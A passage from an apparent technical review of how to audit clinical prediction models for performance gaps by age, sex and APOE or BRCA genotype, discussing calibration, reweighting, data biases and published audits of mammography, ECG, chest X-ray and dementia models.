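| Medium | 20% | 150 | 30 | 200 | 40 |
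| High | 60% | 50 | 30 | 400 | 240 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 300 |

The model flags only patients with a high marker level, so its sensitivity is 30% in younger patients (30 of 100) and 80% in older patients (240 of 300). Specificity is 98% in younger patients and 77% in older ones, and the AUC is 0.74 and 0.81 respectively. Every predicted risk is correct. Sensitivity is lower in younger patients because most of their cases come from the large number of people at low or medium risk, whom the model doesn't flag.

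Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that gaps in error rates often reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Lowering the threshold to 20% only for younger patients would raise the model's sensitivity in that group to 60%, but would leave 200 older people with the same 20% risk unflagged.

Equal rates across groups can also mislead. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), a paper on police searches, shows that the same search and success rates can arise whether or not officers hold two groups to the same standard.

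### Four ways in which patients differ

Pfohl and colleagues describe four basic ways subgroups can differ, which can also occur together. Which performance measures stay equal across subgroups depends partly on whether the model uses subgroup membership as an input.

| Difference between subgroups | Equal if the best model doesn't know the subgroup | Equal if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics | Calibration | Calibration |
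| Prevalence | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Calibration, AUC |
| How the disease presents | Nothing guaranteed | Calibration |
| Risk carried by the same characteristics | Nothing guaranteed | Calibration |

The age example belongs in the first row. The groups have different marker levels, but a given level indicates the same risk in both, so calibration is equal and the other measures can differ.

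In the second row, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Any model that doesn't use the subgroup as an input, even a bad one, has equal sensitivity and specificity in the two groups. However, it will underestimate risk in the group where the disease is more common and overestimate it in the other. Adding the subgroup as an input corrects the risks, but it also moves some patients across the threshold, so sensitivity and specificity become unequal. The AUC stays equal because the order of patients within each group doesn't change.

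In the third row, the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different symptoms or test results, as when a heart attack causes chest pain in one group and mainly breathlessness in the other. A model may be wrong about both groups if the subgroup isn't one of its inputs. Adding that input allows the model to be calibrated in both, but the disease may still be harder to detect in one of them.

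The fourth row covers groups whose risks differ even when the model's inputs are the same. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example from kidney transplants. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and this estimate is less reliable in frail patients with little muscle. The same creatinine level can therefore mean worse kidney function in a frail older patient. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists other causes, including different standards of care, closer follow-up and unmeasured biology.

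Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. Their published settings are simple enough that a reader can calculate how the best possible model would perform at their threshold of 0.5.

| Simulated difference | Does the model know the subgroup? | Sensitivity in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | No | 60% and 4% |
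| Prevalence (50% and 10%) | No | 72% and 72% |
| Prevalence (50% and 10%) | Yes | 84% and 46% |
| Presentation | Yes | 84% and 69% |
| Risk carried by the same characteristics | Yes | 87% and 45% |

The only row with equal sensitivity is also the only row where the model is miscalibrated. For a person whose test result is equally likely with or without the disease, this model predicts a 30% risk in both groups, but the true risks are 50% and 10%. An auditor who looked only at sensitivity would prefer it to the model that predicts the risks correctly.

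### Prognosis and diagnosis

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, offers a rule of thumb for which measures to expect to change. Models that predict a future disease mostly use its causes, such as age and cholesterol. If two groups differ only in those causes, calibration should hold and discrimination (sensitivity, specificity and AUC) should change. Diagnostic models mostly use the effects of a disease, such as fever or a shadow on a scan. If two groups differ only in how common the disease is, discrimination should hold and calibration should change. These are the first two rows of the Pfohl table.

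In van Amsterdam's simulation, patients come from a screening program, a general practice or a hospital. The simulation's parameters imply that the diagnostic model has an AUC of 0.76 in all three, while the prognostic model's AUC is 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. In the prognostic example, the average risk is one-third in both general practice and the hospital. The AUC is lower in the hospital than in general practice only because the hospital patients' risks are closer together, which makes the patients harder to rank.

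Equal prevalence doesn't rule out a difference between patients. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of heart transplants, found AUC differences of 0.030 to 0.069 between groups of recipients. It correctly ruled out prevalence as the cause because first-year death rates among White, Black and Hispanic recipients were within 0.5 percentage points of one another. But risk could still be more spread out in one group than in another, which could also produce a difference in AUC.

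van Amsterdam also checked the rule against 1,170 validations of 342 heart disease models. The relative change in AUC between the original study and later ones varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and there was no calibration data to test the other half of the rule.

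Many models fit neither type. GRAD uses p-tau217, which rises as a result of amyloid buildup, but also age and APOE ε4, which help cause that buildup. Van Amsterdam notes that reviews find sensitivity and specificity varying with prevalence even for diagnostic models.

### Reweighting one group to resemble another

Weighted evaluation tests whether a known difference between patients explains a gap. The auditor chooses the characteristics to control for, called V, and gives more weight to patients in one subgroup who resemble those in the other. To make older patients resemble younger ones, each older patient i gets the weight

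wᵢ = P(younger | Vᵢ) / P(older | Vᵢ),

where the probabilities are the chances that someone with those characteristics is younger or older. The weighted sensitivity is then

Σ wᵢ × flaggedᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the older cases,

where flaggedᵢ is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise.

In the marker example, the weights are 800/400 = 2 for a low marker, 150/200 = 0.75 for a medium one and 50/400 = 0.125 for a high one. The 300 older cases become 40 low-marker, 30 medium-marker and 30 high-marker weighted cases, and the model flags only the high-marker ones. Weighted sensitivity is 30%, the same as in younger patients, so marker levels explain the whole 50-point gap. If a model that also used age had flagged only 20 of the 100 younger cases, the gap would have been 60 points, and 10 points would have remained after weighting.

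*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applied related methods to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model did worse in patients with heart failure than in the general patient population it was trained on, and most of the drop came from differences in patient characteristics.

The result is reliable only if V includes every difference between the patients that affects performance and the auditor estimates the weights accurately. Pfohl (2023) warns in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* that choosing V requires knowledge of the field and that a poor choice can mislead. If V is the model's score, the method tests whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

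Weighting also reduces precision. By a common approximation, the 300 older cases after weighting give about as much information as 94 unweighted ones. Weighting the younger patients to match the older ones is worse, because each younger patient with a high marker gets a weight of 8, and 30 people make up 80% of the weighted cases.

When the groups barely overlap, a few patients with extreme weights can determine the result. Pfohl and colleagues avoid such weights by reweighting the entire dataset, subgroup included, with wᵢ = P(subgroup | Vᵢ), which can't exceed 1. But if nobody outside the subgroup resembles its members, this method compares the subgroup with itself, and any gap disappears whatever its cause. This would happen if an auditor comparing ε4 carriers with non-carriers included genotype in V.

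Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead compare both groups on the kinds of patient they share. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of each group with characteristics x, the shared population is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the marker example, sensitivity in this population is 47% for both age groups. Patients with no counterpart in the other group get no weight, so the comparison does not measure how well the model performs for them, even if it performs badly.

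Pfohl and colleagues confirmed in simulations that weighting on patient characteristics removed the gap only when those characteristics were the sole difference or the groups barely overlapped. They also analyzed California census data, where the true cause of the gaps is unknown. Differences in characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income (950,197 people) than when it predicted public health insurance (729,432 people). For insurance, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions in nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same characteristics had different chances of coverage depending on their race or ethnicity.

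A gap that disappears after weighting can still come from a model fault. Suppose a model does badly in patients with kidney disease, most of whom are older, because its developers trained it on too few of them. Weighting on kidney disease would remove the age gap, even though more training data might fix the problem. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate poor fit of this kind from errors that even the best model would make.

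### When the data are at fault

Three problems with the data can create a gap where the model has no fault, or hide a fault that exists.

Selective enrollment can make a model appear to perform differently between groups. If older people join a study only when they are well enough to travel, the older cases will be unusually mild and the model will seem less sensitive in older patients. Enrollment can also distort predicted risks. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of non-cases from each group, but only 50% of cases from the first group and 25% from the second. For people with a true risk of 50%, a model trained on these data would predict a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The model would still look well calibrated in the enrolled patients, so an auditor could find the error only by learning how people entered the study or by testing the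 model on everyone.

A reference standard that is less accurate in one group can have a larger effect. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% at every age, and 200 of 1,000 older patients have the disease. The reference standard correctly identifies all 200 but also labels 80 healthy older people as cases. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, the model flags 180 of the real cases and 8 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity falls to 67% (188 of 280). If the model instead flags all 80 mislabeled people and no other healthy people, its measured sensitivity is 93% and its measured specificity is 100%. The model could plausibly share the reference standard's errors if it was trained on the same kind of labels.

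Label errors can be common. Roller and colleagues studied a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and about 30% of the labels were wrong on a manual check. They also describe a known tendency to rate children as too urgent. An auditor can have experts recheck a random sample of labels from each subgroup, without seeing the model's output, and then compare the label error rates.

Verification bias arises when patients are more likely to get the reference test if the model flags them. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% in both sexes, and the data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 100 cases in each group. Everyone the model flags has a biopsy, as do half of the unflagged men and a tenth of the unflagged women.

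| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases found | 70 | 70 |
| Missed cases found | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Measured sensitivity | 82% | 96% |
| Measured specificity | 82% | 47% |

The model appears to find a larger share of cases in women because few women with a negative result had a biopsy, so most of the cases it missed went undetected. Counting everyone without a biopsy as healthy would bring specificity back to about 90% but leave sensitivity at 82% in men and 96% in women.

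If doctors chose the unflagged patients for biopsy at random, the auditor can count each biopsied man in this group twice and each biopsied woman ten times. Sensitivity is then 70% in both sexes, although the women's figure depends on three missed cases. If doctors chose patients with worrying symptoms, the auditor also has to account for those symptoms. If no unflagged patient had the reference test, the auditor can estimate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity.

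### Why the AUC falls within a subgroup

A model's AUC tends to be lower within groups defined by one of its inputs than across all patients. Suppose age and a blood marker each follow a bell curve, are unrelated among cases and among non-cases, and are one standard deviation higher on average in cases. The best score adds the two together and has an AUC of 0.84. Among people of exactly the same age, only the marker can separate cases from non-cases, and the AUC is 0.76. A model that used the marker alone would have an AUC of 0.76 both overall and at every age, so the combined score's AUC drops within age groups only because using age raised its overall AUC.

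The genotype-only score from the earlier example is the extreme case. The fall may also help explain why Roller and colleagues' model for predicting deaths in intensive care had a lower AUC in patients over 75 (0.86) than overall (0.89).

A predictor that has the same value for everyone within each subgroup doesn't by itself explain a difference in AUC between them. GRAD's second formula uses ε4 status, which can't help to rank people within either carriers or non-carriers. The lower AUC in carriers in the development cohort therefore needs another explanation, such as chance or carriers' risks being closer together.

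### From a gap to its likely cause

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, an auditor can work through the others in this order:

1. Check the data. Find out how patients in each subgroup entered the study, how accurate the reference standard was for them and who received it. A difference here can invalidate every later step.
2. Compare calibration. If the same score means a different risk in each subgroup, the model may lack an important input or have learned from too few patients in one of them. Different treatment can also be the cause, as in Neher and Wolfson's heart attack data.
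3. If calibration is good, work out the sensitivity to expect. This is the sum of the predicted risks of flagged patients divided by the sum of everyone's predicted risks. In the marker example it is 30/100 for younger patients and 240/300 for older ones. If the observed values match, the different spread of predicted risks accounts for the gap.
4. Reweight on clinical characteristics to learn which differences between the patients matter, and check how much the groups overlap.
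5. Try to build a better model for the weaker subgroup, with more of its patients or new inputs, and test it on patients not used to build it. If it does better, the original model was at fault, even if it was well calibrated.

The last step matters because a calibrated model can still be a poor one. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from neighborhood alone. Its predictions could be calibrated by race, yet the bank could still deny loans to reliable borrowers in poor areas. More training data may also help more than a new input. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), performance was worse in the age groups with fewer training images, and underrepresentation is a plausible cause.

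A serious objection to these adjustments is that explaining a gap can become a way of excusing it. The model in the marker example misses 70 of every 100 younger cases, and correct predicted risks do not help those patients. The characteristics in V may also result from unequal care. If women reach a clinic with more advanced cancer because doctors referred them late, reweighting for cancer stage hides the effect of the delay.

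An accurate model can make unequal care worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that has historically received poor treatment. A model correctly predicts that these patients will do badly, so doctors give a scarce treatment to others, and the group's poor results then seem to confirm the prediction.

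Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary subgroup results. The weighted results help a developer decide whether to retrain the model, while the ordinary results show how many patients the model misses. In the marker example, retraining on the same inputs would not help, so the clinic would have to find a better test for younger patients or follow up those the model doesn't flag.

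## What audits by age, sex and genotype have found

Recent audits of clinical models have found performance gaps by age more often than by sex, and the evidence on genotype comes mostly from studies of APOE ε4 and dementia. Most of these audits tested subgroup differences, but few corrected for the number of tests or repeated the tests in new patients.

### Breast screening

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 from five UK screening services. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round, and counted 2,001 cancers. The AI flagged 91% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 54% of all 2,001, because 1,125 were found later. The first human reader flagged 44% of all 2,001.

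Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the first reader within groups of women defined by age, ethnicity, neighborhood deprivation or breast density. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and found no notable differences. This is good evidence that replacing a reader with the AI would not harm any particular group, but it doesn't show that the AI works equally well in every group. For example, both the AI and the reader could miss more cancers in dense breasts and still perform similarly to each other in that group.

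Two small subgroups failed to meet the margin for sensitivity, but neither result is much evidence of harm. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with an interval from 16.0 points lower to no difference. This gap is consistent with the AI missing one cancer, out of about 21, that the reader found. Among 2,192 women from the most deprived tenth of neighborhoods, the AI's sensitivity was 7.0 points higher, but the interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher.

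The AI also had significantly higher specificity than the reader among women aged 50 to 54, but this may have little to do with age. The UK invites women for their first mammogram in their early fifties, and human readers recall many more women when they have no earlier images to compare. At first screens, the reader recalled 11.8% of women and the AI 7.1%. Judging from the overall figures, the reader recalled about 4.5% at later screens and the AI about 6.4%. An audit that divided women only by age would mix the effect of age with the effect of being screened for the first time.

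Even a study this large can't compare the AI's sensitivity between age bands very precisely. If the 2,001 cancers were spread evenly over four bands, the minimum detectable difference between two bands would be about 9 percentage points for sensitivity and about half a point for specificity.

Equipment made a clearer difference than any demographic characteristic. The AI recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of the 77,840 imaged on an older one, a gap of 4.6 points (95% interval about 3.7 to 5.5). The two groups of women may also have differed, but a similar problem appeared when Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at two London services in 2023. It initially recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, and they had to change the AI's threshold.

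Kelly and colleagues call the subgroup analysis exploratory. The London phase could not replicate it, because its 9,266 screens included only 73 cancers.

### Two models that read ECGs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that uses ECGs to detect a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The test included only people with left bundle branch block, an electrical conduction fault that distorts the ECG and makes a weak left ventricle harder to recognize. The test set had 1,334 ECGs, 710 of them from people with a weak left ventricle, and the overall AUC was 0.899.

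Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 0.940 in patients under 65 and 0.884 in those aged 65 and over, a significant difference by DeLong's test. They also found significant differences by diabetes and by coronary disease, but not by sex. They compared seven characteristics and describe no correction for multiple comparisons.

A bigger concern is that the 1,334 ECGs came from only 468 patients, and Lee and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. The mean and spread of the patients' ages suggest that about a third of the ECGs came from people under 65. With that split, the age gap of 0.056 would have a z of about 3.5 if every ECG were independent. If results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,334 ECGs carry about as much information as 538 independent ones, and z falls to about 2.2. The p-value would then be about 0.03, above the Bonferroni limit of 0.007 for seven tests.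 The age gap is plausible but less certain than it looks, and Lee and colleagues do not report a second test of it.

They suggest that the training data contained too many younger and diabetic patients, but they don't test this, and their own data contain another possible explanation. At its usual threshold, the model flagged 366 of the 624 ECGs from people whose hearts were pumping adequately. About a fifth of these false positives were in people who had had a heart valve replaced, and others were in people who had had bypass surgery, stents or pacemakers. Such conditions alter the ECG and become more common with age, so they could lower the AUC in older patients with any model.

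Some of the false positives may also have been early detections. During follow-up, 38% of the patients with a false positive developed a weak heart, compared with 8.5% of those with a true negative. If the reference standard is only the heart's current function, these warnings count as errors, which would lower the model's measured performance more in an age group where the disease progresses faster.

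Butler and colleagues tested a model for fatal coronary heart disease and report subgroup results from two hospital systems, which makes it a better case for checking replication. The AUCs were 0.85 for men and 0.83 for women in the validation cohort, and 0.76 and 0.73 in a larger test set of about 10,000 patients. Butler and colleagues describe both sex gaps as non-significant.

The second of these is hard to believe. With about 2,000 deaths in each sex, the standard error of the gap should be about 0.010, so a gap of 0.03 would be significant (p ≈ 0.003). Rounding makes the true gap uncertain, but even a gap of 0.02 would be borderline. The smaller cohort's interval, about −0.02 to 0.06, includes 0.03. The model probably ranks men slightly more accurately than women in both places, by an amount too small to matter much in practice.

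Other differences were significant only in the larger test set. These included gaps by hypertension and by diabetes (both p < 0.001), which the smaller set had less power to detect, and gaps between patients aged 70 and over and most other age groups. Six age groups make 15 pairs to compare, and Butler and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Chest X-rays and underdiagnosis

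*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is probably the best-known audit of medical imaging AI. The researchers trained models on three large collections of chest X-rays, and on a combined set, and looked at the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. A person who has a disease but gets this label may go home untreated. They called the share of people with a disease who get this label the underdiagnosis rate, which equals 1 minus the model's sensitivity for disease of any kind. They found that the models consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients, among whom they counted women, Black patients and people with low incomes.

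*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, a quick reply to the audit, argues that the experiment could not distinguish a biased model from biased data. It lists three ways groups in such datasets can differ: the patients themselves may differ, for example in age (population shift), disease may be more common in one group (prevalence shift), or the labels may be less accurate for one group (annotation shift). The reply also objects to choosing a separate threshold for each group and uses a single threshold for everyone.

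Biased labels can also hide a model's errors. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. Suppose 100 women have pneumonia but the labels record only 70 of them. A model that reproduces the labels will flag those 70 and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, although it misses the other 30.

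The 2021 finding could still be right despite this criticism, but it has several possible explanations, and a random split of one collection can't separate them. Later work has also found large gaps, especially by age. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a newer model's underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The two groups contained 29,209 and 25,350 X-rays, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

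However, groups with a high underdiagnosis rate in that study tended to have a low overdiagnosis rate, so the model seldom called healthy people in those groups sick. A shared threshold produces this pattern when scores are lower in one group, whereas a model that was simply worse at reading that group's X-rays would tend to make more errors of both kinds. Scores can be lower even if every predicted risk is correct, because disease is much rarer on the X-rays of young adults than on those of people over 80. Checking calibration in each age group would show whether the lower scores were justified.

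Researchers have also tested whether imaging models encode a patient's age, sex or race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports an experiment that retrained only the last step of disease-detection models to predict these characteristics. The models' internal features contained a good deal of information about age, sex and race, both for X-rays and for images of the eye and skin. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared two models on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The main features of a large pretrained model differed visibly between men and women, while those of a model trained directly on the X-ray collection showed no obvious separation.

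Traces of sex or age in a model's features are weaker evidence of a fault than they may seem. A chest X-ray shows the breasts, the ribs and signs of aging, so even a good model's features would probably contain some of this information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information in its predictions. They explored a combination of methods, including resampling the test set, to study performance gaps by sex and race. An auditor needs to measure these gaps directly, because the features are at most a clue to their cause.

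### Why genotype is harder to audit

Auditors have to choose between hospital records, which often lack genotypes, and research cohorts, which usually include them but in an unusual mix. In a recent analysis of two large American studies of aging and dementia, APOE results were missing for only 1 of 662 participants in OASIS-3 and 11 of 1,237 in ADNI. But people with two copies of ε4 made up 5% of the OASIS-3 group and 10% of the ADNI group, compared with 2.4% of older people in UK Biobank.

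Carriers also differ from non-carriers in ways other than their genes. *APOE ε4 gene dose drives a canonical and predictable topography* (Mendes, Boccalini and colleagues, 2026) describes 676 ADNI participants who all had amyloid in the brain.

| | No ε4 (249 people) | One copy (329) | Two copies (98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| No cognitive impairment | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 47% | 50% | 51% |
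| Dementia | 19% | 29% | 42% |

Even among amyloid-positive people, those with two copies of APOE ε4 were six years younger than non-carriers and more than twice as likely to have dementia. A model that detects advanced disease more easily will probably look more sensitive in carriers for that reason alone. A model that does badly in the oldest patients will also look better in carriers, because they are younger.

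The disease itself may also differ. Mendes and colleagues found that amyloid followed the typical Alzheimer's pattern more closely in carriers, and that scans of people with two copies resembled one another most. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and the total amount of amyloid. A model that reads amyloid scans could therefore perform better on carriers' scans, even at the same stage of disease. Their second cohort, from a clinic in Geneva, included only 12 people with two copies, so they grouped everyone with at least one copy for statistical comparisons in that cohort.

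Even when carriers are combined into one group, healthy patients are often scarce among them. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 409 patients at a memory clinic in Zhengzhou, China. Its published percentages give these totals for the patients with a known genotype.

| | Amyloid on PET | No amyloid on PET | Share with amyloid |
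|---|---|---|---|
| ε4 carriers | 135 | 20 | 87% |
| Non-carriers | 141 | 110 | 56% |

The clinic had many carriers with amyloid, so it could estimate sensitivity about equally well in carriers and non-carriers. But the estimate of specificity in carriers is based on only 20 people, those without amyloid. If specificity were 90% in non-carriers, it would have to be about 32 points lower in carriers for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AUC in carriers is imprecise for the same reason.

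Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom a test classifies correctly, is a particularly poor measure here. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 70% in carriers, and a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90% in non-carriers. With this clinic's mix of patients, its accuracy would be 89% in both groups, but carriers without amyloid would be three times as likely as non-carriers without amyloid to get a false alarm.

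Ancestry also complicates audits by genotype. Only about 1% of Han Chinese people have two copies of ε4, according to Chen and colleagues. To find 200 cases with two copies, for a disease that affects 5% of them, an auditor would have to test about 400,000 people from that population. Pooling populations provides more cases but can create false differences between carriers and non-carriers. In the UK Biobank and Emirati figures given earlier, 28% and 15% of people carry ε4. In a dataset with equal numbers from each, two-thirds of the carriers would be British but fewer than half of the non-carriers. If a model had a sensitivity of 90% in British patients and 80% in Emirati patients, whatever their genotype, its sensitivity would appear about 2 percentage points higher in carriers. Comparing carriers with non-carriers separately in each population removes this error.

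### Predicting cognitive decline

The most direct evidence on an AI model's performance by APOE genotype comes from Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*. They built a random forest that predicts how fast a person will decline each year on a dementia severity scale from 0 to 18 and on the MMSE, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. The inputs were 48 items such as age, test scores and APOE genotype, plus 35 measurements from brain scans.

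Hüppi and colleagues trained the model on all 662 people in OASIS-3 and tested it on all 1,237 in ADNI, then did the reverse. They recorded each person's absolute error, the size of the difference between predicted and actual decline. The average error rose with age, severity of cognitive impairment and number of ε4 copies, and was higher in men than in women.

Hüppi and colleagues used more careful statistics than most audits, testing the differences between subgroups directly and applying Holm's correction. People with two copies of ε4, of whom there were only 35 in OASIS-3 and 122 in ADNI, differed significantly from those with one or none. Using two cohorts is also a strength, since the model was not trained on the people it was tested on. The article's text gives only the direction of each difference, but a chart plots the average error in every subgroup, so readers can estimate the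 size of each difference.

A larger error doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, because some people's decline is harder to predict. Healthy people barely change from year to year, so a prediction of no change is nearly right for most of them. People with dementia may decline quickly or slowly, so predictions for them can be much further off.

Hüppi and colleagues trained and tested the model separately within each cohort. Overall, it explained about the same share of the variation in decline on the severity scale in both, 42% in OASIS-3 and 41% in ADNI. Its average error was still larger in ADNI, at 0.41 points a year against 0.24 in OASIS-3, largely because the rate of decline varied much more among ADNI participants, with a standard deviation of 0.96 points a year against 0.61.

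Differences in disease stage could produce the whole ε4 gradient, even if genotype made no difference within each stage. Suppose the average error is 0.2 points a year in people without impairment, 0.4 in those with mild impairment and 0.9 in those with dementia, whatever their genotype. With the mix of stages that Mendes and colleagues report, the average error would be 0.43 in people with no ε4, 0.50 in those with one copy and 0.60 in those with two. The error rates for each stage are invented, and the Mendes sample includes only people with amyloid. Age can't explain the gradient in this way, because carriers in ADNI tended to be younger and the error was smaller in younger people.

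The outcome is also less certain for some people than for others. Hüppi and colleagues calculated each person's rate of decline by fitting a line to as few as three visits. A line fitted to three visits in one year is much less reliable than one fitted to ten visits over ten years. If people with dementia leave a study sooner, their measured decline will be noisier, and even a perfect model would have larger errors for them.

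To test whether genotype itself matters, a later study could compare carriers with non-carriers at the same stage and with similar lengths of follow-up. It could also report whether the model predicts too much or too little decline in each group, which can't be seen from the absolute error. Hüppi and colleagues examined the direction of errors by sex. Among patients who truly improved, men were slightly more likely than women to be predicted to worsen, by 2.6 to 5.6 percentage points, and the difference was in the same direction for both scales and in both cohorts. That consistency makes the sex gap more convincing than the significance test alone would.

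### Blood tests for p-tau217

Tests for p-tau217 measure a single biomarker and are not AI models, but they are a useful comparison because a model that relies on a blood marker may also work less well in groups where the marker does.

Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, tested an automated version of the phospho-tau217 blood test in 1,767 patients with cognitive symptoms. The patients came from four specialist clinics and a group of primary care practices in Sweden, Spain and Italy. The reference standard was a spinal fluid test, or an amyloid scan for the 87 people who had no spinal fluid sample. Palmqvist and colleagues chose the threshold at one clinic and applied it unchanged everywhere else.

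| Age | Accuracy | 95% interval | p-value, compared with under 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 73 | 91% | 88% to 92% | |
| 73 to 79 | 87% | 85% to 90% | 0.046 |
| 80 and over | 83% | 79% to 88% | 0.003 |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 8 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 13. Palmqvist and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The p-value of 0.003 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 16 tests, but the p-value of 0.046 would not remain significant after a correction for even two. The age difference was partly replicated across cohorts. Accuracy was lower in older patients in every cohort except the one from Brescia, although the difference was not significant in primary care alone.

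Blood levels of p-tau217 may explain the age gap. Older patients with Alzheimer's disease had lower levels than younger patients with it, while older patients without the disease had higher levels than younger ones. The two groups therefore overlap more in old age, and no threshold can fully separate them. Kidney disease raises p-tau217 and is more common in older people, but the age gap remained when Palmqvist and colleagues excluded patients who had it.

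The test can also be used with two thresholds. Patients who fall between them get an intermediate result and are not counted in the accuracy figures. With this method, accuracy no longer differed significantly by age, but the share of intermediate results rose to about a fifth in older patients. Some results that would have been wrong were now intermediate. An audit of any model that gives intermediate results, including GRAD, should therefore report the share of patients who get them in each subgroup.

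Age did not affect the accuracy of another blood test, which uses mass spectrometry to measure p-tau217 as a percentage of the same protein without the added phosphate. This suggests that the age gap is partly a limitation of the test discussed above.

Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or APOE genotype. This is more informative than most null results because the study included 930 women, 837 men and about 760 ε4 carriers, so the minimum detectable gap was about 4 points for both sex and carrier status. But similar accuracy can hide opposite differences in sensitivity and specificity, as in the Zhengzhou example, and this is a particular risk for genotype.

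In Zhengzhou, the AUC for p-tau217 was 0.89 in carriers, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.98. The overall AUC was 0.92 in patients with frozen blood samples and 0.94 in those with fresh ones. Chen and colleagues describe the result in carriers as slightly lower but report no test of the difference. The interval is wide and includes both overall figures, so the data are consistent with either no gap or a large one.

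In the clinic sample, p-tau217 was about 21% higher in ε4 carriers after adjustment for amyloid status, age and several other factors (p = 0.02). If this difference holds among people without amyloid, a shared threshold will produce more false positives in carriers. Chen and colleagues suggest that ε4 may raise p-tau217 through inflammation or other processes unrelated to amyloid. These carriers may also have early amyloid that a scan can't yet detect. However, Palmqvist and colleagues found no difference in p-tau217 by carrier status in their larger study.

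The AUC was also lower in carriers in GRAD's development cohort and in the model that Vanderlip and Stark tested. All these results are in the same direction, but none is precise, and carriers' narrower range of risk could explain some of the difference. The largest study found no gap in accuracy. It is plausible that models perform slightly worse in carriers, but a study would need a few hundred carriers without amyloid to settle the question.

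### BRCA variants and polygenic scores

Other genes raise the same difficulties, sometimes more severely. Harmful variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, and BRCA1 tumors more often have the smooth, rounded outline of a harmless lump, so there is a good clinical reason to audit mammography AI in carriers. But only about 1 woman in 200 to 500 carries such a variant, so a dataset the size of the one Kelly and colleagues used would contain perhaps 230 to 580 carriers. Even if cancer were five times as common in carriers as in the other women, they would have only about 20 to 50 cancers, and the smallest detectable gap in sensitivity would be about 20 to 30 percentage points.

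The true number of carriers in routine screening data is probably even lower, because the UK offers known carriers regular MRI scans in a separate program. The high-risk clinics that look after these women would be a better source of data for an audit. Carriers there start screening younger, when breasts tend to be denser, so the auditor would need to compare them with non-carriers of similar age and breast density.

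A polygenic score combines many common variants, each with a small effect. For each person it is

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₖgₖ,

where g is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Unlike APOE genotype, the score is itself a prediction, so an auditor can measure its AUC and calibration by age, sex and ancestry in the same way as for any other model.

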